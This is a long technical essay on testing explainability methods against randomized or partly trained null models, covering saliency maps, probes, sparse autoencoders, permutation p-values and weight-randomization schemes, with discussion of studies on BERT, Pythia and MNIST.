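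Researchers still rank methods by the test. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) compared explainers for networks that assign a map of annual temperatures to the right decade. One of its measures was the average rank correlation between explanations before and after perturbing the weights of each layer. The gradient and three methods that average it over noisy copies of the input, the network or both scored best. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation did worse on this measure but better on tests that alter the input. A similar reversal, in a very different field, prompted Binder and colleagues' paper.

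Bommer and colleagues attribute the gradient's lower faithfulness scores to the fact that it measures sensitivity, while methods that multiply by the input measure how much each input contributed. Hiding a feature tests its contribution, so the gradient starts at a disadvantage. On this reading, the faithfulness and randomization tests can disagree even when both are sound, and a method's rank on one is a poor guide to its overall quality. Bommer and colleagues chose a version of relevance propagation for their own task despite its lower randomization score, and suggested adding a gradient-based method to show other aspects of the decision.

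A comparison between variants of one method is easier to defend when the difference has an explanation independent of the similarity scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reinitialized the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and compared versions of an explainer that splits the network at different depths. Splitting at an early layer gave maps that hardly changed. The paper attributes this to how the explainer propagates relevance, which makes the final weights largely insignificant. The similarity scores are consistent with that explanation, so the conclusion does not rest on the scores alone. The paper cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and presents the test as a complementary check.

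### Explainers that read a lower layer

A sparse autoencoder or a verbalizer often reads the activations of a single layer. Randomizing only the layers above that layer leaves those activations, φ(x), unchanged. A fixed explainer will then return the same result, apart from any sampling randomness in a verbalizer's output. An explainer retrained on φ(x) will differ from the old one only as much as two explainers trained on the original model would differ from each other. In a cascade from the output, the similarity would therefore stay at its maximum until the randomization reached the layer the explainer reads.

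An explanation meant to describe a layer's activations can rightly stay the same when the tester randomizes only later layers, because those activations have not changed. This reasoning does not apply to a map that explains a class score, because the score depends on every layer, or to a selector network that the tester retrains, because the classifier's output guides its training. To test a sparse autoencoder or a verbalizer, the tester has to randomize the layer that the explainer reads or the layers below it. Dembinsky and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps the weights and inserts a random activation vector at a chosen layer, but this again gives a fixed verbalizer unfamiliar activations.

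The unchanged result does matter if users want to know what the model will do with the information at that layer. Suppose a verbalizer describes the model as about to refuse a request. Whether it refuses also depends on the layers above, and the verbalizer would produce the same description if those layers were random. The description may still predict the trained model's refusals if activations of that kind usually precede them, but showing this requires observing what the trained model does next.

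Activations also keep some information about the input when the lower layers are randomized. Language models are usually transformers, which have skip connections that carry each token's vector up past the random layers and add it to their output. Each token has its own vector, even if the vectors are random, so the activations higher up still carry information about which token the model is processing. This may partly explain why Heap and colleagues found so many latents tied to particular tokens in their randomized models. To that extent, such latents accurately describe a randomized transformer, and a faithful explainer should find them.

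## The case for judging an explainer against many null models

A random network can have an orderly and sometimes accurate explanation, so an explanation of a trained network is hard to judge without knowing how good explanations of random networks usually are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that testers should measure this experimentally, and that an explanation counts as a finding about the trained network only if it fits better than the explanations the same method gives for random computation.

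The title refers to a brain-imaging study from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis of the time tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck. The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. Some summary measures of the random network's activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive, at p < 0.05. A correction for the number of tests would remove these correlations, but it would not help with the harder problem of a result that is far above chance for both trained and random networks.

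### The procedure

The tester first chooses a statistic T, a number for how well an explanation fits the model it came from. For a probe, T could be its accuracy on new examples. For an attribution map, the paper suggests the correlation between the importance values and the effects of actually changing the inputs. The test then has five steps:

1. Apply the explainer to the studied model and compute T.
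2. Draw B null models, for instance by redrawing all the weights B times.
3. Apply the whole explainer to each null model, including any training the explainer needs, and compute T each time.
4. Count k, the number of null values at least as high as the studied model's value.
5. Compute p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

If the studied model were another draw from the null distribution, its T would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. The chance of ranking in the top k + 1 would then be (k + 1)/(B + 1), which is the formula for p. The 1 added to both k and B counts the studied model as one of the draws. Without it, a model that ranked above every null model would get p = 0, which no finite number of draws can justify.

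The number of null models limits how small p can be. With one null model, the studied model comes either first or second, so p is 0.5 or 1. Adding more images or texts does not help, because they all pass through the same random network. With 19 null models, p reaches 0.05 if the studied model beats them all, and with 99 it can reach 0.01. With 99, p is still 0.05 when four null models do as well as the studied model, so a single null model that scores well by chance matters less. The guarantee against false positives holds for any number of null models.

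When the explainer is learned, the spread of the null values also includes variation from retraining, as long as each null explainer has its own random seed.

### Similarities without a threshold

Output comparisons usually have no agreed threshold for a pass. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* reports one rank correlation for each of its seven methods, between 0.11 and 0.49, but doesn't report how much it would vary if the tester randomized the classifier's last layer again. The paper uses t-tests elsewhere to check whether its method's advantage over its rivals is significant, but not here. A reader cannot tell whether the gap between the paper's own method, at 0.18, and the gradient, at 0.30, would remain if the layer were randomized again, or whether 0.18 is low enough to pass.

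Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, ran a more thorough test on explainers that justify a prediction by showing a similar training example. They compared 14 similarity measures, each of which ranks the training examples by relevance to a new input. For 500 inputs, they correlated the rankings from a trained model with those from a random model, and they repeated the procedure 10 times. They counted correlations near zero as passes, and failed some measures for correlations above 0.7 on two of the datasets. Three of the 14 compare only the raw inputs, so their correlation is exactly 1. These verdicts are reasonable at the extremes, but there is no rule for a correlation of 0.4, and the repetitions don't supply one because they only show how stable a correlation is.

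When the tester compares scores, the p-value provides a threshold with a defined meaning. If the tester passes explanations at p ≤ 0.05, a model that was itself a null draw would pass at most one time in 20. The p-value does not transfer directly to comparisons of outputs, because comparing the studied model's map with B null maps gives B similarities and no separate value for the studied model to rank among them. The tester needs a reference from two runs of the explainer on the same model, as with retrained explainers. This would expose an explainer that adds noise, because its two runs would also differ. But a formula such as the gradient returns the same map every time, so any change exceeds the reference, and the tester still has to decide how large a change matters.

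A reference of this kind also has to match the comparison it is used to judge. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measures how much a stage of training changes a language model's activations, relative to the variation between runs with different seeds. One stage had no repeated runs, so the paper could only compare a similarity of 0.796 with the 0.903 between two runs of a different training algorithm. It treats that comparison as descriptive. Using 0.903 as a proper null would be what the paper calls the "borrowed-null error".

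### Ten untrained music classifiers

audioLIME, the explainer for music classifiers in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, weights the components of a recording by switching them on and off and fitting a linear model to the classifier's responses. Some component gets the largest weight even when the classifier is untrained, so a single explanation is almost no evidence for or against the explainer.

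The paper's trained classifiers had learned to rely on drums. The researchers trained them to tell guitar from piano on recordings in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. When the drums accompanied the piano instead, accuracy fell from over 99 per cent to about 13 per cent in one version of the experiment and 5 per cent in the other. audioLIME ranked the drums as most important in over 99 per cent of the cases where a classifier wrongly answered "guitar". For ten untrained classifiers, the most important component seemed to vary at random from song to song. This contrast is informative because it compares how the rankings are distributed over many songs and several networks.

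The researchers judged this contrast by eye, but it could easily be tested by letting T be the share of songs for which the drums come first. With one trained classifier and ten untrained ones, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. But the researchers had also trained ten classifiers. If all ten had a higher share than all ten untrained ones, the probability of that split by chance would be 1 in 184,756. The tester should compute the share separately for each network. An untrained classifier might respond consistently to the drums because they are loud, and a faithful explainer should then rank them first for that network. Pooling the ten networks could hide this.

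### Trained language models against a hundred random ones

*Dead Salmons* applies the full procedure to probes, with 100 null models in each of three experiments. In the first, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations of each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the probes on random networks. A likely reason is that single words often reveal the sentiment, and random layers still carry information about which words are present. Training may still have helped, since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers and might have been significant with a larger sample.

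In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The trained model beat the random ones only in the middle layers. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since the vectors for individual tokens already provide much of it. The comparison with random networks measures what the trained layers add.

The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained token vectors but had random weights in the layers above. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. That share fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

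Linear probes therefore passed for geography in the final layers and failed for sentiment in every layer. This procedure tests a particular finding, such as "layer 12 represents location", so one p-value cannot show that an explainer is reliable for general use.

### The cost of more draws

A probe takes little computing to train, so using a hundred null models is practical. The paper argues that the procedure need not take much computing for large models either, because many explainers need no retraining and some null models require no more than one pass through the network. A learned explainer, however, has to be retrained for every null model. At the training times that Karvonen and colleagues reported for activation oracles, 19 null models would take 190 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 99 would take 990. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 19 would take 1,710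 GPU-hours.

One of the paper's low-compute null models randomly rotates the activations, but this is of little use if the sparse autoencoder is retrained. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the new autoencoder can learn the old directions in rotated form, and its latents will be active on the same texts as before. T should then be about the same for the null model and the studied model, regardless of what the studied model has learned. Keeping the autoencoder fixed would change the result, but largely because it wasn't trained on rotated activations.

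Testing many findings requires more null models. At a threshold of 0.05, about one null finding in 20 passes by luck, so *Dead Salmons* goes too far in claiming that no such artifacts can remain after full reinitialization. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) applies it when looking for neurons that respond to particular concepts. For the 12 layers of BERT, the threshold becomes 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 null models. A dictionary with 10,000 latents requires 199,999, each with its own autoencoder. Testing one statistic for the whole dictionary, such as the mean score of its latents, avoids this, but the result supports no claim about any single latent.

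### What a small p-value leaves open

The choice of T can make a perfectly faithful explainer fail the test. In the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient predicts exactly how the output changes when either input rises by one, whatever the weights are. If T measures how well the explanation predicts such changes, T is at its maximum for the studied model and for every null model. Then k equals B and p is 1, even though the gradient depends entirely on the weights. The same would happen to any explainer that describes random networks as accurately as trained ones.

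This is a serious limit, because *Dead Salmons* proposes statistics of this kind for attribution maps and for circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly account for some behaviour. The procedure works best for testing claims that training created a structure, using a T that should be higher when the structure is present. For testing whether an explanation correctly describes its own model, the useful comparison is with other explanations of that model.

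A small p-value is also evidence against only the null that the tester chose. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, researchers often test whether an explanation is significantly better than a random or naive one. Such a null is easy to beat. If T gives better scores to maps that highlight the object in a photograph, an edge detector will probably beat randomly scattered pixels without using the network. The null hypothesis in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* is that no neuron is associated with any concept more than another. An untrained network could violate this null too, since its neurons may respond differently to different inputs.

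Networks with random weights are a stricter null, but *Dead Salmons* calls ruling out such artifacts "a low bar". It recommends that testers state which null models they used, because each tests something different. In the geography experiment, the null models kept the trained token vectors, so the test could only detect what the later layers added. Redrawing the token vectors as well would have tested whether the whole model had learned anything about location. With results for both, a reader could tell how much of the structure was already in the token vectors, which even a very small p-value against one null would leave unclear.

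A small p-value can also come with a small effect. In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026), a classifier used recordings of brain signals to guess which of ten digits a person was silently saying. It was right 22.6 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. The researchers shuffled the 1,000 test labels 100,000 times without retraining the classifier, and no shuffle matched its accuracy, which gives p = 1/100,001. An accuracy of 12.3 per cent would have been enough for p ≤ 0.01. More shuffles would lower the smallest possible p-value without making the classifier more accurate.

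Counting significant results can mislead in the same way. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) scored how well a simulator predicted the activations of latents in sparse autoencoders for images. For one autoencoder, the mean score was about 0.05, yet the correlation between predicted and actual activations was significant at p < 0.05 for 56.7 per cent of the latents. Some positive and negative scores may have cancelled out in the mean, but the share of significant latents is still a poor guide to how useful the predictions are.

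Measuring the effect in standard deviations of the null values does not fully solve this, because the result depends on how much the null models vary. In the geography experiment, an advantage of 25 standard deviations would be 5 percentage points if the random networks had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but 25 percentage points if they had a standard deviation of 1 point. For each kind of null model, a tester should therefore report the difference in the original units, such as percentage points of accuracy, along with the spread of the null values and the number of draws.

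## Which properties of the trained weights a null model should keep

A tester who redraws a network's weights has to choose a distribution to draw them from. Training arranges the weights in a useful pattern, but it also changes cruder properties, such as their average size and the number of very large values. If the null model differs from the studied model in all these respects, any of them could make their explanations differ. Several null models therefore keep some of the cruder properties and destroy the pattern.

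### A small matrix randomized in three ways

Suppose a trained layer has three inputs and three units, whose weights are (9, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The first unit responds strongly to the first input. The second measures how far the second input exceeds the third, and the third unit measures the reverse. The nine weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.9, mostly because of the 9.

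Standard initialization ignores the trained values. A common rule draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. Here n is 3, so the standard deviation is 0.58. The largest of the nine new weights will typically have an absolute value of about 1. Each new row's length (the square root of its summed squares) will also be about 1, while the trained rows have lengths of 9, 1.4 and 1.4.

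Gaussian matching draws the weights from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. The squared weights still sum to 85 on average, so the overall scale is preserved. But the outlier usually disappears, since fewer than 3 per cent of such matrices contain a weight of 9 or more. The total is instead spread evenly across the matrix in moderately large weights, and a typical row has a length of about 5.3.

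Shuffling moves the trained values to new positions, for example to rows (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, 9) and (−1, 0, 1). The mean, the variance and the outlier stay exactly the same, but the strongest connection now runs from the third input to the second unit, and no two rows are opposites any more. If the big weights in a large matrix cluster in a few rows or columns, shuffling scatters them. Shuffling within each row instead preserves the row's length (its norm), and so the overall strength of each unit.

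Reordering whole units does not produce a null model. If the tester swaps two rows of a weight matrix, together with the matching columns in the next layer's matrix, the network computes exactly the same outputs. A faithful explanation should therefore stay the same, apart from the numbering of the units.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0, the model's own initial weights | The architecture and the values from which training started | Everything that training changed, including scale |
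| Fresh standard initialization | The architecture and the initializer's scale | The same, plus any link to the original starting values |
| Gaussian matching | The mean and variance of each trained matrix | Outliers and the arrangement of the weights |
| Shuffling | Every trained value, including outliers | The positions of the values |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The learned vector for each token | What the layers learned |
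| Graded noise | An adjustable share of the trained pattern | The rest, starting with the small weights |

### Starting values and scale

The weights at step 0 are statistically similar to a fresh draw from the initializer, but the trained model started from the step 0 weights. A weight that began at 0.5 may have moved only to 0.6, so the trained weights can still resemble the initial ones. In an output comparison, some similarity between the two explanations may therefore come from the shared starting values rather than a fault in the explainer. Fresh draws avoid this problem. A tester can also make as many as needed for a p-value, whereas each training run has only one step 0.

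Neither null has the scale of the trained weights, which can matter a lot in a transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Suppose a token's first vector has length 1 and ten random layers each add an unrelated vector. The first vector accounts for 91 per cent of the final squared length if the added vectors have length 0.1, but only 9 per cent if they have length 1. A sparse autoencoder trained on the final vectors would mostly fit token identities in the first case and the output of random layers in the second, although neither network has learned anything.

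If the tester keeps the verbalizer fixed, matching the scale makes the null model's activations more similar to those the verbalizer was trained on, but they may still point in directions that were absent from its training.

### Adding noise by degrees

The nulls so far destroy the whole pattern of a matrix at once. A tester who wants to know how much damage it takes to change an explanation can mix the trained weights with noise. Adding the noise directly would enlarge the weights: noise with the same standard deviation as the matrix raises the total standard deviation by 41 per cent. The following mixture avoids that:

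W(t) = μ + √(1−t) (W − μ) + √t · s · ε

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the trained matrix W, each entry of ε is a standard normal draw, and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the weights are the trained ones, and at t = 1 the result is Gaussian matching. As t increases, the expected mean stays at μ and the variance stays close to s², while the correlation with the trained weights falls as √(1−t).

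The noise changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. In the small matrix at t = 0.1, the outlier averages 8.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.92. The first unit barely changes, but the noise is nearly as large as the weights of the other two units. An explanation that depends mainly on large weights will therefore look robust. Scaling the noise to each weight would affect the weights more evenly, but weights that are zero would stay zero.

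The tester can record the network's prediction error alongside the explainer's score at each level of noise. If the predictions are no better than a random network's by t = 0.2 but the score doesn't fall until t = 0.9, the score depends very little on whatever made the predictions good. A learned explainer needs a new training run at every level, so a full curve would take a lot of compute. Noise also removes structure in an order that may be unrelated to the order in which the network learned it, so a noisy model can't replace an early checkpoint.

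### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues compared several of these nulls on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the initial weights. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text for each. They covered every layer in the smaller models, every second layer in the 1-billion-parameter model, and every fourth layer in the largest.

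The null models were the model at step 0 and two versions of Gaussian matching. One version redrew all the weights, including the embeddings. The other kept the trained embeddings and output matrix, which converts the final vectors into predictions.

They also ran a control that leaves the trained layers unchanged but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs. The activations in this control carry no consistent information about which words are present, whereas in the null with redrawn embeddings, a word such as "tasks" keeps the same meaningless vector throughout the text.

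For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, described each latent from texts that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the latent. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

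The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. Results were similar in a variant of the test where the language model judges whole passages instead of marked tokens. They were also similar when the autoencoders were trained on a billion tokens for two of the models, and across a range of dictionary sizes for another. The control was also often much harder for the autoencoders to reconstruct.

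Samples of 100 latents can show that scores are close, but not that they are equal. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure), the difference between two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.04. Heap and colleagues repeated the runs with five random seeds only for the smallest model.

Step 0 resembled the trained model less than the scale-matched nulls did, most clearly in the total activation of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the size of the weights is responsible. Total activation grows with the size of the vectors the autoencoder reconstructs, so matching the scale should bring it closer to the trained value whatever the latents represent. The closer resemblance is therefore less impressive, and it does not show that random models with larger weights have more meaningful latents. Testers have good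 reason to match scale before comparing such measures.

### Counting the tokens behind a latent

In the largest model with all its weights redrawn, one latent was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have nothing in common except the token. A latent from the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

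Heap and colleagues measured this difference with token entropy. For each latent, they took the texts that activated it most and added up its activation on each token. Dividing by the total gives a share pₜ for each token t, and the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

A latent active only on "Stark" has zero entropy. One with 60 per cent of its activation on "Development" and 40 per cent on "Authority" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and one with its activation spread evenly over 16 tokens has 4 bits. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but did not follow the same pattern in the random models.

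Plotting each latent's score against its entropy is more informative than entropy alone, because a latent can have high entropy without being meaningful. The control's latents had consistently high entropy and low scores, since they were active on many unrelated tokens and no description fitted them. For the random models, scores fell as entropy rose, so descriptions worked worst for latents that responded to many different tokens. The trained model had some latents with high entropy and high scores, meaning that a single description covered a varied set of tokens. These latents are hard to detect from the average score because it also includes many simple ones.

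Heap and colleagues narrowed their conclusions between versions of the paper. In the first version, they took the similar scores as a sign that sparse autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the January 2026 revision, they explicitly decline to claim that autoencoders capture nothing beyond what random transformers contain. They limit the criticism to average scores and recommend that researchers routinely include random baselines and measures of how abstract the latents are. The entropy results support the narrower claim better than the original one.

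### Shuffled weights in a one-layer transformer

In an earlier experiment, a random model scored higher than the trained one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on the 512 hidden neurons of a one-layer transformer. They made their null model by shuffling the entries of each trained weight matrix. A language model, Claude 2, described each latent and then predicted its activation on new passages. Each model's score was the median rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

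Some of the shuffled model's latents were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature", and scored high because they are so easy to describe. The rest were active on seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and scored about as badly as individual neurons. The trained model had fewer single-token latents, and their activity was less strictly limited to one token. Its other latents scored higher than the shuffled model's other latents. Bricken and colleagues conclude that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the text can explain.

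The trained model also scored higher on two other measures, partly because of how the null model was constructed. Human ratings were higher for the trained latents, on a scale that gives up to three of its 14 points for sensible effects on the next token. In the other test, Claude 2 used a latent's description to judge which next tokens the latent makes more likely. Median accuracy was 74 per cent for the trained model and 50 per cent, which is chance, for the shuffled one. Shuffling the output weights makes a latent's effects on the next token meaningless, so the null model would score badly on this test however good its dictionary was. The 74 per cent still suggests that the trained model uses its latents in keeping with their descriptions, because the autoencoder is trained without access to the output weights.

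Bricken and colleagues also found latents that token entropy would misclassify. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Each has an entropy close to zero, like the "Stark" latent, but telling these contexts apart requires more than recognizing the token. A tester can distinguish the two kinds of latent by checking whether a latent is active on every occurrence of its token or only on some. The passages that Claude 2 had to predict included some where a latent's top tokens appeared outside their usual contexts.

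The two studies differ in model depth, the activations they used, dictionary size and scoring method, as well as in their null models. The outliers that shuffling keeps and Gaussian matching removes therefore may not explain the different results. Running both nulls on the same Pythia model would isolate the effect of the outliers.

### Scores based on labelled texts

A description score can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance what a latent should represent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) mostly use texts with known labels in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. In one experiment, they trained autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and on the same layer at step 0, before any training.

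In the sparse probing test, the tester picks the latent, or handful of latents, whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as being about a nurse. A simple classifier then predicts the property from those latents alone. Latents from step 0 predicted it at most slightly better than the raw activations did, while latents from the trained model did much better.

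Part of this gap comes from the models, not the dictionaries. A classifier with access to the full activations reached 94 per cent accuracy on the trained model and 84 per cent on the random one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best single latents reached 72 and 67 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Each dictionary would then have captured half of the improvement over guessing that its model allowed. The five-point gap would show that the trained model contains more information about the property, but not that its dictionary isolates that information better.

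A second test uses a classifier trained only on texts about male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender to predict profession. The tester switches off the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much the classifier improves on a balanced set of texts. The trained model also did better on this test, which suggests that its dictionary separates gender from profession more cleanly.

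Targeted probe perturbation gave the opposite result, with the step 0 model scoring higher. This test trains a classifier for each of several classes, then switches off the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the others. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the test was designed to compare dictionaries for a single model, and classifiers on the step 0 model start from a lower accuracy.

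The lower starting accuracy cannot by itself explain the result, since a classifier that starts at 84 per cent has less accuracy to lose than one that starts at 94. A more likely reason is that classifiers on a random model depend on a few words that strongly indicate a class. Switching off the latents for those words would then remove most of the evidence for one class without affecting the others. A trained model may represent the same class in many overlapping ways, so the classifier still works after the tester switches off some of them. If this is right, a high score means that the evidence for a class is concentrated in a few latents, which is not always a sign of learning.

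The trained model also had slightly higher description scores. *SAEBench* suggests that Heap and colleagues may have found a closer match because they used marked tokens instead of whole passages. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since they also got similar scores with whole passages on the same model. They also used dictionaries about eight times as large and a different language model as the judge.

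In a board game, the tester knows where every piece stands and can check latents against a complete record of the board. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers trained on chess games, which found a clear advantage for the trained model. No comparable record exists for ordinary text, so labelled properties can cover only a small part of what a language model represents.

### Two readings of a near-tie

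When trained and random models get similar description scores, the score may not be sensitive enough to detect what training added. Some results from Heap and colleagues support this reading. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they trained very small dictionaries, with only twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries and four latents active at once. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the full-sized ones but got similar description scores. The score does respond to some faults, since dictionaries trained on only a million tokens scored much worse in the later layers.

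The other reading is that the autoencoder accurately describes structure that a random network passes on from the text. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z records how active each feature is, with only a few of its many entries nonzero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same features are active and only their directions have changed. A good autoencoder could find those features after a random layer as well as after a trained one.

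Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which about five of 512 features were active at a time. With well-chosen settings, autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly. The data were also easier to represent with few latents than random noise with the same mean and variance. That difference nearly disappeared after both passed through a small random network, because the outputs were fairly sparse for both inputs. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers. But sparse structure unrelated to the text could only help the autoencoder reconstruct activations, not make the latents easier to describe from the texts that activate them.

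Changing the embeddings tests the second reading. The null with redrawn embeddings still has one constant vector per token and gets high scores, while the control, which has no constant vectors, gets low ones. This suggests that the random networks pass on token identity. A null that keeps the trained embeddings also includes whatever the model has learned about relations between words, so comparing it with the redrawn null shows whether those relations affect the score.

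The control does not exactly match the nulls, because it combines random vectors with trained layers and the vectors have a variance of 1, whatever the variance of the trained embeddings. A cleaner comparison would use the same random layers twice, once with a fixed random vector for each token and once with a new random vector at every occurrence, both drawn with the variance of the trained embeddings. Any difference in scores would then come from token identity alone.

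To test whether the score is too weak, the tester needs a null that matches the trained model in everything except the learned pattern, so shuffling or Gaussian matching is a better choice than step 0. The tester should also compare latents of similar token entropy. When Bricken and colleagues set aside the single-token latents, the trained model scored higher than the shuffled one, whereas the shuffled model had scored higher before. In Heap and colleagues' plots, only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high scores. The score can therefore detect some of what training added, but averaging over all latents hides it. Reporting how many latents have high entropy, and how well those score, will show a difference that the overall average can miss.

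## What early checkpoints, other training runs and other tasks can show

A random network differs from a trained one in many ways. It cannot do the task, and it also lacks more general products of training, such as filters tuned to ordinary photographs. A comparison model that has had some training is closer to the studied model, so the tester can ask a narrower question. Before running the test, the tester has to work out whether a faithful explanation should change between the two models, because sometimes it should not.

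| Comparison model | What it has learned | What a faithful explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on permuted labels | To match each training image to an arbitrary label | Change where it reflects the true relation between images and labels |
| Early checkpoint | Part of what the final model knows | Differ in what training added later and agree on the rest |
| Trained on another task | A different use of the same inputs | Move to the features that the other task needs |
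| Another random seed | The same task, with different weights | Often stay similar |

Two networks trained from different random seeds can have unrelated weights and still rely on the same words or pixels, so similar explanations may be correct. In the usual randomization test, by contrast, the explanation should change. An edge detector ignores the network and would also give similar results for both, so comparing seeds is only useful alongside a comparison in which the explanation should change.

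### Training on permuted labels

Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with shuffled training labels. The networks reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, which they could only do by memorizing them, and did no better than chance on new images. The researchers compared explanations of test images from these networks with explanations from networks trained on the correct labels.

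The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, both changed substantially. GradCAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit, which would look plausible to a person checking the map. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the digit remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for explanations of a properly trained network.

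However, the surviving shape is weak evidence against an explainer. A network that memorizes images still has to tell them apart, and in MNIST it can only do so by the strokes, so a faithful map could highlight the digit for both networks. How much each stroke matters for a given class should change, as should whether it counts for or against that class, and the sign changes in integrated gradients may reflect this. The experiment also has no second network trained on the correct labels, so it is unclear how much of the change in any method's maps comes from the labels and how much from training again.

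Language models learn to predict the next token, so they have no separate labels to permute. A tester would instead have to alter the training text, for instance by shuffling its words, and pretrain a new model on it.

### When the task makes the maps agree

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task can make a sound explainer fail a randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a centred digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also represent the image well, in which case its map could reasonably highlight the digit too. The two maps would then agree whether or not the explainer is sound. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object that matches the label.

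They express the argument as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the model M and the map S. The map depends on the image and the model, which gives the arrows X → S and M → S. The task determines what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses, which gives T → M and T → X. The model and the map are therefore also connected by the path M ← T → X → S, which has nothing to do with the model's effect on the map. To remove this influence, Yona and Greenfeld take the task into account explicitly:

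Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks, such as recognizing digits.

For their simplest new task, Yona and Greenfeld delete half of the digit from a random half of the images and train a network to tell which images are damaged. Suppose the tester considers this task and ordinary digit recognition equally likely. All ordinary MNIST images are intact, but only half of the new task's images are, so an intact image has weights of 2/3 for the ordinary task and 1/3 for the new one. If Guided Backpropagation gives the trained and random networks the same map on the ordinary task, but maps that differ by d on the new one, Λ is d/3. Yona and Greenfeld report almost no difference on the ordinary task and a clear difference on the new one.

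Two further tasks use images with more than one object:

- In the added-shape task, each MNIST image gets a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing. One network learns to identify the addition and another learns to identify the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. For the same image, the maps of each network highlight the object that it needs.
- In the paired-image task, each input consists of two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Five classes, including espresso, determine the label, and photographs from five other classes are distractors. After fine-tuning, an image classifier called ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 20. Its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while the maps of a random network and of the classifier before fine-tuning covered both.

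Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on all these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and that a test both can pass may be too weak to be useful. Their evidence is mostly example maps, without similarity scores over many images.

The causal argument is weaker than the experiments. The extra path in the graph runs through the image, and the original test blocks that path by holding the image fixed. The objection is still a reason not to generalize from one or two tasks. But the proposed formula makes the test easy to pass, since a difference on any one task makes Λ nonzero unless differences on other tasks cancel it.

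Guided Backpropagation's success also does not show that it uses the upper layers. The comparisons replace or retrain the whole network, and a network trained to ignore baboons can learn lower-layer filters that barely respond to them. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that Guided Backpropagation depends mainly on the lower layers. One check would be to compute a "banana" map and an "espresso" map for the same pair of photographs. If both highlighted the espresso equally, the method would show which regions the network responds to but not why it scores one class higher.

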